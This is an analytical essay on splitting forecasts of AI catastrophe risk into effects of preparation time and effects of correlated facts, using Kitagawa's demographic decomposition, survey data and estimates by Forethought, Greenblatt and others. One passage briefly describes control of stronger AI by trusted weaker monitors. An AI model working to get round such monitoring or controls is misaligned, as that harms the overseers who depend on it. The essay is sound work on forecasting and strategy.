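A town of pensioners has more deaths per thousand people than a town of young families, even if people of the same age are equally healthy in both. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to split such a difference into two parts, one due to the towns' different mixes of ages and the other due to different death rates among people of the same age.

The economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, who didn't know her work, published a similar method for wage gaps in 1973. Their method uses regression, so it can also handle characteristics measured on a scale. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) shows that the two methods give identical results when the outcome is yes-or-no and everyone falls into exactly one category. A catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so a forecaster who sorts worlds into "easy" and "hard" needs only Kitagawa's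 arithmetic.

Part of the gap in risk between worlds where AGI comes early and worlds where it comes late comes from their different mixtures of easy and hard worlds. The rest comes from different risks within the same kind of world. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, a study of ethnic and gender gaps in the UK, uses the term "differential exposure" for the first kind of difference and "differential vulnerability" for the second.

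In an earlier example, easy worlds made up 80% of early arrivals and 20% of late ones, and the arrival date itself did not affect the risk. Suppose now that extra time does lower the risk, and lowers it most in easy worlds. The numbers are again invented.

| | AGI comes early | AGI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Share of worlds where scaling is easy | 80% | 20% |
| Risk in easy worlds | 50% | 30% |
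| Risk in hard worlds | 15% | 10% |
| Overall risk | 43% | 14% |

The overall figures are weighted averages. They are 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 15% = 43% for early arrival and 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14% for late arrival, a gap of 29 points.

To divide the gap, we can start from the early column and change one thing at a time. If we change the date first and keep the early mixture of worlds, the risk becomes 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10%, or 26%. Changing the mixture then lowers it to 14%. In this order, preparation time accounts for 17 points and the mixture for 12.

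If we change the mixture first and keep the early risks, the risk becomes 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 15%, or 22%. Changing the date then lowers it to 14%. In this order, preparation time accounts for only 8 points and the mixture for 21.

The answers differ because extra time removes 20 points of risk in an easy world and 5 points in a hard one, so it removes more risk on average when most worlds are easy.

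Kitagawa had two ways of dealing with this. The first averages the two groups before multiplying:

part due to time = average share × difference in risk, added up over the kinds of world

part due to the mixture = average risk × difference in share, added up over the kinds of world

On average, half of the worlds are easy, so time accounts for 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 5 = 12.5 points of the gap, and the mixture accounts for the other 16.5. Her second method uses the smaller figure for each part, 8 points for time and 12 for the mixture, and reports the remaining 9 points separately. These appear only when early arrival and an easy world occur together, so they don't belong to either part alone.

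### Eight points, seventeen or twelve and a half

The share of the gap due to lost time could therefore be 28%, 43% or 59% under the same beliefs, depending on exactly which question is being asked.

Economists read the 17 points as an effect on the "treated", a term from medical trials for the people who received the drug. *Decomposition Methods in Economics* (Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo, 2010) explains the idea with trade unions. Union members earn more than other workers partly because of the union and partly because they differ in other ways, such as education. Comparing members with similar non-members gives the effect of unions on members' pay. Non-members might gain more or less from joining.

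In the AGI example, early worlds are the treated group. Risk in those worlds would have been 17 points lower if AGI had come late. In the late worlds, bringing AGI forward would add 8 points of risk. The second figure is smaller because most late worlds are hard ones, where the date matters less.

If easy and hard worlds are equally likely, making AGI come early rather than late in every world would change the risk by 12.5 points. Kitagawa's average gives the same figure here only because early and late arrival are also equally likely. If AGI had a 25% chance of coming early, only 35% of all worlds would be easy, and changing the date in all of them would change the risk by 0.35 × 20 + 0.65 × 5, or about 10 points. Kitagawa's average would still be 12.5, so although it is a sensible convention for dividing a gap, it doesn't generally measure the effect of changing the date.

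The choice of mixture can even change the sign of extra time's effect. Suppose extra time lowers the risk from 50% to 40% in easy worlds but raises it from 10% to 20% in hard ones, where chips accumulate while developers look for a missing idea. Extra time then lowers the risk by 6 points under the early mixture and raises it by 6 points under the late one. These effects average to zero, even though extra time changes the risk by 10 points in every world.

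Such reversals happen with real data. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) compared death rates among men and women in intensive care, using 139 subsets of one set of hospital records. In one subset, the death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men. The paper estimated how much of that gap came from differences in the patients' condition on admission. Weighing those differences by the pattern of deaths among women gave an estimate that men's condition raised their risk by 2.1 points. Using the pattern among men instead gave an estimate that it lowered their risk by 0.7 points, although that figure was too small to distinguish from zero.

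At least one part changed sign in 27 of the 139 subsets with ordinary linear regression, and in 76 with a large pretrained model. Only 2 of the 27 changes and 19 of the 76 were statistically significant at the 5% level, so most could have been due to chance. But the researchers also show mathematically that more data and a correct model don't remove the problem. They recommend always reporting both versions, because averaging two figures with opposite signs hides the disagreement. A forecaster who divides her risk gap should also report both.

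### Differences that the sorting misses

The example so far relies on the strong assumption that an easy world where AGI came late shows what would have happened in an easy world where it came early if there had been more time. Scaling was easy in both, so something else must have held AGI back in the late one.

Suppose that in half of the late, easy worlds, governments saw the danger and stopped AGI, and the risk is 15%. In the other half, investment collapsed, and the risk is 45%. The average is 30%, as in the table. In the early, easy worlds, no government could stop AGI. A delay that didn't make those governments more capable would lower the risk from 50% to 45%, not to 30%. Using the early mixture, time would then account for 5 points of the gap instead of 17. The other 12 came from capable governments, which the forecaster hadn't considered when she sorted the worlds.

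Fortin and colleagues call the condition that rules this out ignorability. It requires any hidden features that affect the risk to be equally common in early and late worlds of the same kind. This is hard to believe for AGI, because nearly everything that could delay AGI might also affect the risk. For similar reasons, Fortin and colleagues warn that a decomposition doesn't generally show what causes what. They also mention an old objection to studies of unions, that present non-union wages don't show what everyone would earn without unions, because those wages would probably change if unions disappeared.

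A forecaster can partly fix this by sorting worlds more finely, for example by government capability as well as difficulty. But each added fact increases the number of orders in which the changes can be made, from two with time and one other fact to 24 with time and three others. The part of the gap due to time may be different in many of these orders. As before, she must also leave out anything that extra time could bring about, such as a treaty being in force when AGI arrives.

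Kitagawa's method is therefore most useful for checking whether a forecaster's beliefs are consistent. It can't show how preparation time affects risk, because she has to estimate the risk in each kind of world at each date, and those estimates already reflect her opinion about that effect.

### When early worlds are safer

Easy scaling makes early worlds more dangerous in these examples, which widens the risk gap. A correlated fact can also make early worlds safer and hide some of the effect of having less time to prepare. For example, early AGI is more likely to use present methods, which include training on human writing, and models trained this way may be safer.

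Suppose that 80% of early AGIs and 20% of late ones use present methods. Suppose also that new methods raise the risk by 20 percentage points, and that extra time lowers it by 20 points whichever methods developers use.

| | AGI comes early | AGI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Share of worlds with present methods | 80% | 20% |
| Risk with present methods | 45% | 25% |
| Risk with new methods | 65% | 45% |
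| Overall risk | 49% | 41% |

A forecaster with these beliefs would report a gap of 8 points. Time accounts for 20 points and the mixture of methods for minus 12, so the share due to time is 250%. The order of the changes doesn't matter because time helps equally with both methods.

If new methods were 35 percentage points more dangerous instead of 20, the overall risks would be 52% for early AGI and 53% for late AGI. The forecaster would then say that the date hardly matters, or that late AGI is slightly worse, while still believing that extra time with the same methods lowers the risk by 20 points. Similar risk estimates for early and late AGI are therefore not good evidence that someone thinks preparation is useless. Percentage shares of so small a gap aren't meaningful, so it is better to report the parts in points.

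A real delay wouldn't necessarily reduce the risk by 20 points, because researchers could spend the extra years inventing the more dangerous methods. If a delay led to new methods as often as late arrival does in the table, the risk would fall by only 8 points, from 49% to 41%. If a treaty delayed AGI and somehow kept developers on present methods, the risk would fall by the full 20 points, to 29%. Like the races discussed earlier, methods are partly an effect of the date, and a forecaster who counts them only as part of the mixture will overstate what a delay can achieve.

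### Forethought's three reasons

MacAskill and Taylor, in Forethought's note, give three main reasons to expect a lower risk of AI takeover if AGI arrives later. More people and money will have gone into preventing takeover, society will know more, and takeoff will probably be slower. Most of what they wrote can be sorted into effects of the arrival date and facts that the date is evidence for, though they weren't trying to make that distinction.

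| Reason | What the extra years would cause | What a late date reveals | Mostly due to |
|---|---|---|---|
| More resources | The safety field keeps growing, and governments and donors have longer to notice the problem | Takeoff will be slower, so institutions have more warning before they must spend | Time |
| More knowledge | Researchers have eight to eighteen more years of work in science, philosophy, mathematics and cybersecurity | Little | Time |
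| Slower takeoff | Little, and extra chips could make takeoff faster | AI is hard to improve | Correlated facts |

Resources can grow a great deal in that time. MacAskill and Taylor estimate that the effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much AI safety work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year, and they think this growth could continue. At that rate, its resources would multiply by about two to six in eight years and by about six to 55 in eighteen years. They acknowledge that a movement can also shrink, lose its money or change its values.

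Growth on that scale doesn't lower the risk in proportion. MacAskill and Taylor expect fewer outstanding opportunities on longer timelines, partly because others will already be funding the best work. They also think the safety community would have less influence over the leading AI projects. Many of its members now work at or with the leading companies, so a new safety technique has a fair chance of being used. That influence could fade if other companies took the lead, a government ran the project, or the work moved to China. Most of those changes take time, so extra years make them more likely, which reduces the part of the gap that preparation time can explain.

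Knowledge is the clearest case, because ten more years of cybersecurity research would happen in both easy and hard worlds. However, MacAskill and Taylor expect AI at roughly the present level to speed up this research. A delay would keep that benefit if it limited only more capable systems, but would lose it if it restricted the use of existing AI.

Slower takeoff in worlds where AGI arrives late belongs mostly with the correlated facts. One argument for expecting it is that AI that is hard to improve arrives late and then advances slowly, but a delay wouldn't make AI any harder to improve. Another is that a late intelligence explosion is more likely to depend on expanding chip production, which is slower than improving software. But if software alone could drive a fast takeoff in 2027, delaying AGI until 2045 wouldn't remove that possibility. The delay would probably also leave chip production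 more automated, so it could expand faster.

Takeoff speed also affects how much the other two reasons matter. In their view, the main ways of preventing a takeover use trusted, weaker AI systems to control stronger ones. The trusted systems would monitor the stronger ones, help train them, protect critical computer systems and work on alignment. If capabilities rise very quickly, the trusted systems soon fall too far behind to do this. A delayed easy world could have six times as many safety researchers and another decade of knowledge, but only a few weeks to use them. In Kitagawa's three-part version, some of the benefit would fall in the part assigned to neither time nor the mixture.

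So a delay could bring about most of what two of the three reasons describe, but little of the third. MacAskill and Taylor attached no numbers to the reasons, so it doesn't follow that time explains two thirds of the difference in risk. Someone who thinks takeoff speed decides the outcome could accept all three reasons and still expect little from a delay.

### What the 2022 answers allow

In the worked example, three risk figures are enough to divide the gap for the early worlds: 43% if AGI comes early, 14% if it was going to come late anyway, and 26% if it was on course to come early but something delayed it. Respondents to Lifland's thread gave the first two kinds of figure, but he didn't ask for the third.

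The division works for averages but not for medians, so the thread's medians can't be used here. Among the 37 people who gave a risk for both 2025 to 2030 and 2040 to 2060, the average falls from 64% to 40%, a gap of 24 points. How much of that gap a delay would close depends on what we assume about the missing figure.

| Assumption | Average risk in early worlds after a delay | Effect of the delay |
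|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | Anything from a fall of 64 points to a rise of 36 |
| Extra time never raises the risk | 0% to 64% | A fall of 0 to 64 points |
| With the same amount of time, early worlds are at least as dangerous as late ones | 40% to 100% | Anything from a fall of 24 points to a rise of 36 |
| Both | 40% to 64% | A fall of 0 to 24 points |

Even with both assumptions, the share due to time could be anything from nothing to the whole gap. Both assumptions are also open to doubt. The first fails if spare chips pile up and make takeoff much more dangerous, and the second if present methods are much safer than whatever replaces them.

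The size of the gap still limits which explanations are plausible. A yes-or-no fact contributes the difference in how common it is between early and late worlds, multiplied by how much it adds to the risk. A fact that is 60 points more common in early worlds would have to add 40 points to the risk to explain all 24 points by itself. A fact that is less than 24 points more common can't explain the whole gap, even if catastrophe is certain with it and impossible without it.

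Takeoff speed may fall short on that test. In 2023, Tom Davidson put the chance of a takeoff of under a year at 40% if AGI needed relatively little computation, and at 25% if it needed 100,000 times more. If those two cases represent early and late worlds, fast takeoff is 15 percentage points more likely in the early ones. Even if fast takeoff added 50 points to the risk, it would explain only 7.5 points of the 24-point gap. The 2022 respondents may have believed, as Kokotajlo perhaps did, in a much stronger link between early AGI and fast takeoff than Davidson did. Otherwise, most of the gap in their answers must have come from lost time, races or other correlated facts.

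Respondents' written reasons can narrow the range further for individuals. Lifland's own answers fell from 60% to 50% between the same two bands, and nearly everything he wrote was about what people could do with extra time. His missing figure was therefore probably close to 50%, and time probably accounts for most of his 10-point gap. Very few other respondents explained their answers, so this reasoning can't be extended to the whole group.

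### Surveys that come close

A survey could avoid most of this guesswork by asking for the risk at several arrival dates while holding takeoff speed, methods or the degree of competition fixed. No well-known survey seems to have done this, though two surveys have done part of it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers that a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public gave in May and June 2026. The panel considered two scenarios for 2030: slow progress, in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. A catastrophe was defined as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The table gives the median expert's answers.

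| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

This panel is more recent than the 2022 thread, and its members didn't volunteer on a forum about AI risk. But the two scenarios differ in everything that goes with fast progress. Rapid progress by 2030 means AGI was easy to build as well as early. The slow scenario also includes futures in which AGI comes in 2045 or never comes, so its lower risk partly reflects fewer years with AGI before 2100.

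The optimistic and pessimistic experts disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity, but both wrote that faster progress raises the risk by leaving policy and society less time to adapt. However, nobody asked them to estimate the risk with rapid progress and more time to adapt, or with slow progress and less, so we can't attribute the fivefold difference by 2100 to lost time.

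In *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, Bensinger (2021) came much closer to isolating preparation. He asked people working on long-term AI risk how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. He asked them to compare our world with an "otherwise maximally similar" one that had made a huge research effort. His example was 10,000 top researchers, running as computer emulations of human brains, who work together for 200 subjective years well before AGI arrives. The emulation technology would somehow change nothing else.

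About 117 people received the survey and 44 answered. The median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%, so a typical respondent thought that research could make a large difference even if nothing else changed. We can't infer from the survey how much five or fifteen more years would help, because two million researcher-years are far more than any ordinary delay could provide and Bensinger didn't ask about different arrival dates. His question also covered any drastic loss of value, and one respondent complained that this could include a future that was merely much less wonderful than the best possible one.

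The comments show how hard it is to stop people from inferring correlated facts just by telling them to hold other facts fixed. One respondent reasoned that a civilisation willing to do so much research first must also be willing to give up speed and competitiveness, and that this patience would itself remove most of the risk. Another thought that a world with such a large technical effort would also put far more into governance and ethics, and wasn't sure how to treat this.

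In a further comment, a respondent who had answered 15% explained that they took the question to mean researchers would finish their work and hand a blueprint to whoever built AGI, who might not follow it. If the same researchers had instead spent the 200 years carefully building the first AGI themselves, the respondent would have credited them with preventing about 30 points of risk. This respondent therefore valued work near and during the construction of AGI roughly twice as much as work that ended before construction began.

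### Equal slopes and different views of delay

Forecasters who give the same risk for each arrival date can still expect very different effects from a delay. Everyone in the next table puts the risk at 43% for early AGI and 14% for late AGI, as in the worked example. They disagree about how much a delay would change the risk, which surveys haven't asked about.

| What the forecaster believes | Risk in early worlds after a delay | Effect of the delay |
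|---|---|---|
| The date only reveals how hard AGI is to build | 43% | None |
| Easy worlds are more dangerous, and extra time helps | 26% | Lowers the risk by 17 points |
| Early and late worlds differ only in preparation time | 14% | Lowers the risk by 29 points |
| Early worlds use safer methods, and a delay wouldn't replace them | 4% | Lowers the risk by 39 points |
| Easy worlds are more dangerous, and spare chips outweigh any preparation | 48% | Raises the risk by 5 points |

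The forecaster who expects no benefit from a delay and the one who expects 29 points may disagree about whether alignment research makes progress, and about how strongly an early date suggests that AGI was easy to build. More evidence about the speed of alignment research would change the first forecaster's view of a delay, but might do little to change her view of how dangerous early worlds are. The forecaster who expects a delay to do harm could agree with the others about research and still object that chips would accumulate in the meantime. A treaty that limited chip production might change her mind.

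The same problem affects comparisons between real people. Someone else could have given the same answers that Lifland gave in the thread in 2022 because she thought early AGI meant a slightly faster takeoff. But only Lifland would have had a reason to expect a fifteen-year delay to lower the risk by anything like 10 points.

A survey could separate the effects of preparation time and correlated facts with one additional question, asking each forecaster to estimate the risk if AGI had been on course to arrive in 2029 but was held back until 2045. The question should specify what caused the delay and what happened to the stock of chips. Otherwise, respondents might supply their own explanation, as Bensinger's did when they took a great deal of research as a sign of a patient civilisation.

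## Which decisions need which probability

That extra question matters to people whose decisions would change when AGI arrives. Many other people who use AI forecasts don't need the answer. Researchers choosing a project and donors choosing when to spend have almost no influence over the date. They need to know what the world will be like if AGI arrives on a given date, and what they could achieve in it.

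### Planning for a date you can't choose

Suppose officials are writing an emergency plan to use if AGI arrives by 2030. In an earlier example, a fast takeoff had a 52% chance given early arrival, but only a 40% chance if someone forced AGI to come early in every world. The officials should plan on 52%. They will use the plan only in futures where AGI came early without their help, and in most of those futures AI was easy to improve. The early date is only a sign of this, but that doesn't matter for their plan.

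They still have to think causally about the plan itself. The benefit of a piece of work, added up over the possible dates, is

Σ P(T) × [P(C | T, do(no work)) − P(C | T, do(work))]

In the formula, the date T is something they learn, and the work is something they do. The part in square brackets is often called leverage. The formula fails if the work noticeably changes the date. For example, a company that expects AGI soon might join the race hoping to make it safer, and cause AGI to arrive sooner by joining.

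### What a rescued future is worth

In Forethought's note, MacAskill and Taylor point out that preventing an AI takeover is worth less if a dictatorship or a war ruins the future anyway. They therefore multiply the reduction in takeover risk by the value of the future without a takeover. To estimate that value, they each guessed four probabilities, all conditional on there being no takeover and on the previous steps going well.

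| Probability of | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| Avoiding other global catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| Avoiding failures of moral reflection or of bargaining between value systems | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
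| All four | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

The future without a takeover is therefore worth 29% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case on Taylor's figures, and 54% more on MacAskill's. The note rounds this to 30–50%. Most of the difference comes from the last two probabilities, which are the hardest to estimate. Taylor calls her numbers for them "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure of the last one.

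For 2045 the value falls again, to 0.14 for Taylor and 0.043 for MacAskill, mainly because China would probably have more influence. (Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, which makes the fall smaller but doesn't affect the comparison between 2027 and 2035.)

These figures are conditional on when AGI arrives, so a donor can use them to choose which date to prepare for, but she can't infer from them that delaying AGI from 2027 to 2035 would make the future 30–50% more valuable.

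On these figures, a researcher who could lower takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case should focus on 2027 only if she could lower it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points in that case. MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that people who know the field well and can start work immediately would meet this threshold, because there would be too little time to train anyone else.

The note advises funders to aim for dates closer to 2035. Tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend usefully before the end of 2027, but by 2035 new organisations could have grown enough to use the money. A slower takeoff might also leave a period in which donors could pay for huge numbers of controlled, human-level AI researchers.

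It tentatively points people towards 2045 if they work on improving the future in other ways, such as preventing coups. Their work helps only if AI doesn't take over, and MacAskill and Taylor think humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if AGI arrives later.

### Greenblatt's case for short timelines

Ord argued in his essay for taking a wide range of dates seriously. Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of it in a reply, but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. He argued that early dates are more neglected, and that they are easier to prepare for because less will have changed by then. He also thinks they are riskier, which gives most kinds of work more leverage, and that people may think more practically about events that are close. He gave full automation of AI research about a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He expected work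 aimed at early dates to be more useful if AGI came late than work aimed at late dates would be if it came early.

He disagrees with MacAskill and Taylor less than it might seem. His advice is mainly about where skilled people should put their labour, and they also think experienced people who can start now should concentrate on early dates. He is most sympathetic to the objection that a lot of work should go into improving the future rather than preventing takeover, and that such work has more leverage on longer timelines. He doesn't currently accept either claim, but says he is very uncertain.

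Higher risk doesn't always give a project more leverage. Suppose a project multiplies the odds of avoiding catastrophe by 1.1, whatever the date. It lowers the risk most when the risk is near 50%, and very little when the risk is close to 0% or 100%. In Lifland's 2022 thread, Greenblatt put the risk at 53% for AGI in 2025 to 2030 and 30% for 2040 to 2060. On his estimates, the project would lower the risk by 2.4 points in the early period and 2.0 points in the late one, which is a slight reason to focus on early dates. Kokotajlo gave 90% and 50% for the same periods, and on his estimates the project would lower the risk by only 0.9 points early and 2.4 points late. He would need some other reason to focus on early dates, such as the neglect that Greenblatt describes.

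### A threefold weight

*Timelines to what?* (2026) puts numbers on some of these arguments. Its author, tlevin, who works at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, starts from when people will make the most important decisions about AI, which may be before or after AGI arrives. In conversation, Greenblatt endorsed the shares in the first row of the table. The second row gives extra weight to early dates because they are more neglected and easier to target.

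| | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of important decisions | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| Leverage | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Share after weighting | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |

The threefold weight has a weak basis. It comes from the median answers to a slightly different question in Coefficient Giving's 2024 internal survey. The post calls this reuse crude and says the numbers are quite possibly "totally wrong", though it also says the arguments for more extreme ratios are about as good as those for milder ones.

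The post applies the weights to someone considering a master's degree in public policy. She would study through 2027 and 2028, then be 40% more effective from 2029 through 2036. Under the unweighted shares, she would give up 15 units of useful work before 2029 and gain 18 (40% of the next 45), so the degree is worth taking. Under the weighted shares, she would give up 44 units and gain only 17.

She would skip the degree if early work were more than 1.2 times as effective as work between 2029 and 2036, so the weight doesn't have to be exactly three. Forethought's estimate that a rescued future is worth more in 2035 would reduce the weight to about 2, if the people surveyed in 2024 hadn't already allowed for this. She would still skip the degree. Someone choosing between two jobs with a smaller difference in timing might need a much better estimate.

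### What a delay buys

A government deciding whether to slow AI development is in a different position, because its decision could change when AGI arrives. Suppose its adviser puts the risk of catastrophe at 60% if AGI comes by 2030 and 45% if it comes ten years later. These estimates don't by themselves show that a ten-year delay would lower the risk by 15 points.

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. The comparison also helps explain the adviser's mistake. Surgeons operate immediately on patients who are too ill to wait, so hospital records could show more deaths after early operations even if waiting helped nobody. Her 45% likewise applies to different worlds, where AGI would have come late anyway. A world where AGI would have come early but was delayed may be more dangerous than those worlds, or safer.

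The result depends on how the government delays AGI. Suppose the adviser thinks that ten more years of preparation would normally remove 12 points of risk, and that the other 3 points of her gap reflect how easy AGI is to build. The table uses invented numbers to show what she might expect from three policies in a world where AGI was on course to arrive by 2030.

| Policy | Effect of extra preparation | Other effects | Risk after the delay |
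|---|---|---|---|
| A treaty limits chips and opens AI companies to inspectors | −12 points | −8 points | 40% |
| Governments ban large training runs, but factories keep making chips | −12 points | +9 points | 57% |
| One country evades a ban through a secret military programme | −4 points | +9 points | 65% |

The treaty lowers the risk by 20 points. That is more than the gap between her two forecasts because few worlds where AGI simply came late would have had such inspections. The training ban lowers the risk by only 3 points. In the last case, safety researchers can't study the most advanced systems, so the extra years help less, and the delay makes the world more dangerous.

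Serious proposals for delaying superintelligence differ in what they restrict, so a forecaster would need a separate risk estimate for each version, even if all of them produced superintelligence in 2040. Under the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* plan, governments try to hold back new algorithms while companies continue to add computing power. A commenter on the project's announcement suggested the reverse, letting algorithms improve but tightly restricting the supply of chips, and thought this could often gain 15 to 30 years. If someone discovered a much more efficient algorithm during the delay, the *AI 2040* plan would leave far more computing power available to run it. In response, Kokotajlo proposes agreeing in advance to destroy data centres built after the deal if the deal collapses.

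The government also has to decide before it knows when AGI would otherwise arrive. If the adviser thinks early arrival has a 40% chance, her overall risk estimate is 51%. If the treaty would lower the risk by 20 points in the early futures and leave it unchanged in the others, it would lower her overall estimate by 8 points, to 43%.

Using the wrong probability can reverse a decision. Bostrom's model, which counts only people alive today, assumes that about 2.5% die each year, so about 22% would die during a ten-year wait. Those who lived through a successful launch could expect to live another 1,400 years. In a world where AGI is on course for 2030, an immediate launch carries a 60% risk, so on average 40 of every 100 people alive today would reach that future. If the adviser used her 45% figure as the risk after the delay, she would expect 43 to reach it and would recommend waiting. But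 the training ban leaves the risk at 57%, so only about 33 would reach it. With the treaty, about 47 would.

On these values, she should support the treaty and oppose the ban, but her survey answers would have led her to support any ten-year delay. Someone who also cares about future generations might support the ban too, since even 3 points of extra safety could outweigh the deaths during the wait.

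A decision to speed up AGI needs the same kind of estimate. A company that moves AGI from 2040 to 2030 won't necessarily add 15 points of risk. It might add more if it saves time by skipping safety tests, or less if most of the danger in early worlds comes from features that the company's decision doesn't affect.

### A treaty that is also good news

Some policies would change the risk and also reveal something about the people who adopted them. For example, the "verified slowdown" between the United States and China that Axios describes in its report on *AI 2040* would give the world more time. It would also show that the two governments could cooperate on AI, which is encouraging apart from the extra time.

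Suppose governments are good at cooperating in 40 of 100 futures and are more likely to sign a treaty in those futures. The treaty lowers the risk by 10 points whether or not they cooperate well.

| | Treaty | No treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Governments cooperate well | 30 futures, 6 catastrophes | 10 futures, 3 catastrophes |
| Governments cooperate badly | 10 futures, 5 catastrophes | 50 futures, 30 catastrophes |
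| All futures | 40 futures, 11 catastrophes | 60 futures, 33 catastrophes |

The risk is 27.5% given a treaty and 55% given no treaty. The treaty causes 10 points of that difference. The other 17.5 points arise because governments that sign treaties already tend to be better at cooperating.

The example leaves out the possibility that news of the treaty would make other countries more confident that agreements on AI can work, and so lead them to join. The treaty would cause that extra cooperation, so any resulting fall in risk belongs with the 10 points. The two governments' ability to cooperate doesn't belong there, because they had it before they signed.

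A donor who reads that the treaty has been signed should lower her estimate of the risk to 27.5% and may decide to work on something else. An official deciding whether to sign usually needs to know how much signing would reduce the risk, which is 10 points. Suppose the official thinks the treaty would also do other harm, as bad as 15 extra points of risk. A causal decision theorist would refuse to sign, because that harm outweighs the 10-point reduction.

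An official who follows evidential decision theory would also count what signing reveals about how well the governments cooperate. If signing were her only clue, she would count the full 27.5 points and sign. But she has probably attended the negotiations and already knows a good deal about both governments. Signing lowers her estimate of the risk from 30% to 20% if she knows that they cooperate well, and from 60% to 50% if she knows that they cooperate badly. In both cases she counts 10 points and refuses, as the causal theorist does.

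Evidential and causal decision theory disagree only if a decision-maker's choice tells her something she couldn't find out beforehand. Suppose two governments that tend to reason alike decide separately whether to hold back. An evidential theorist would treat her government's restraint as evidence that the other will also hold back, while a causal theorist would reply that her decision can't affect what the other does. Inspections would remove much of this disagreement, because each government could make its promise to hold back conditional on the other's restraint. Each government's restraint would then influence the other, and both theories would count that benefit.

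Campaigners can mistakenly use the donor's calculation when they need the official's. Greenblatt estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7% under his ten-year international Plan A and at 75% under Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. Kokotajlo gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan in *AI 2040*. Both low estimates depend on governments being willing to carry out an ambitious agreement. If a campaign barely persuaded two reluctant governments to sign, the result would be closer to the table's second row, where half the futures with a treaty still end in catastrophe. The campaign would have lowered the risk from 60% to 50%, which could easily justify the effort, but it wouldn't have created the willingness on which the low estimates depend.
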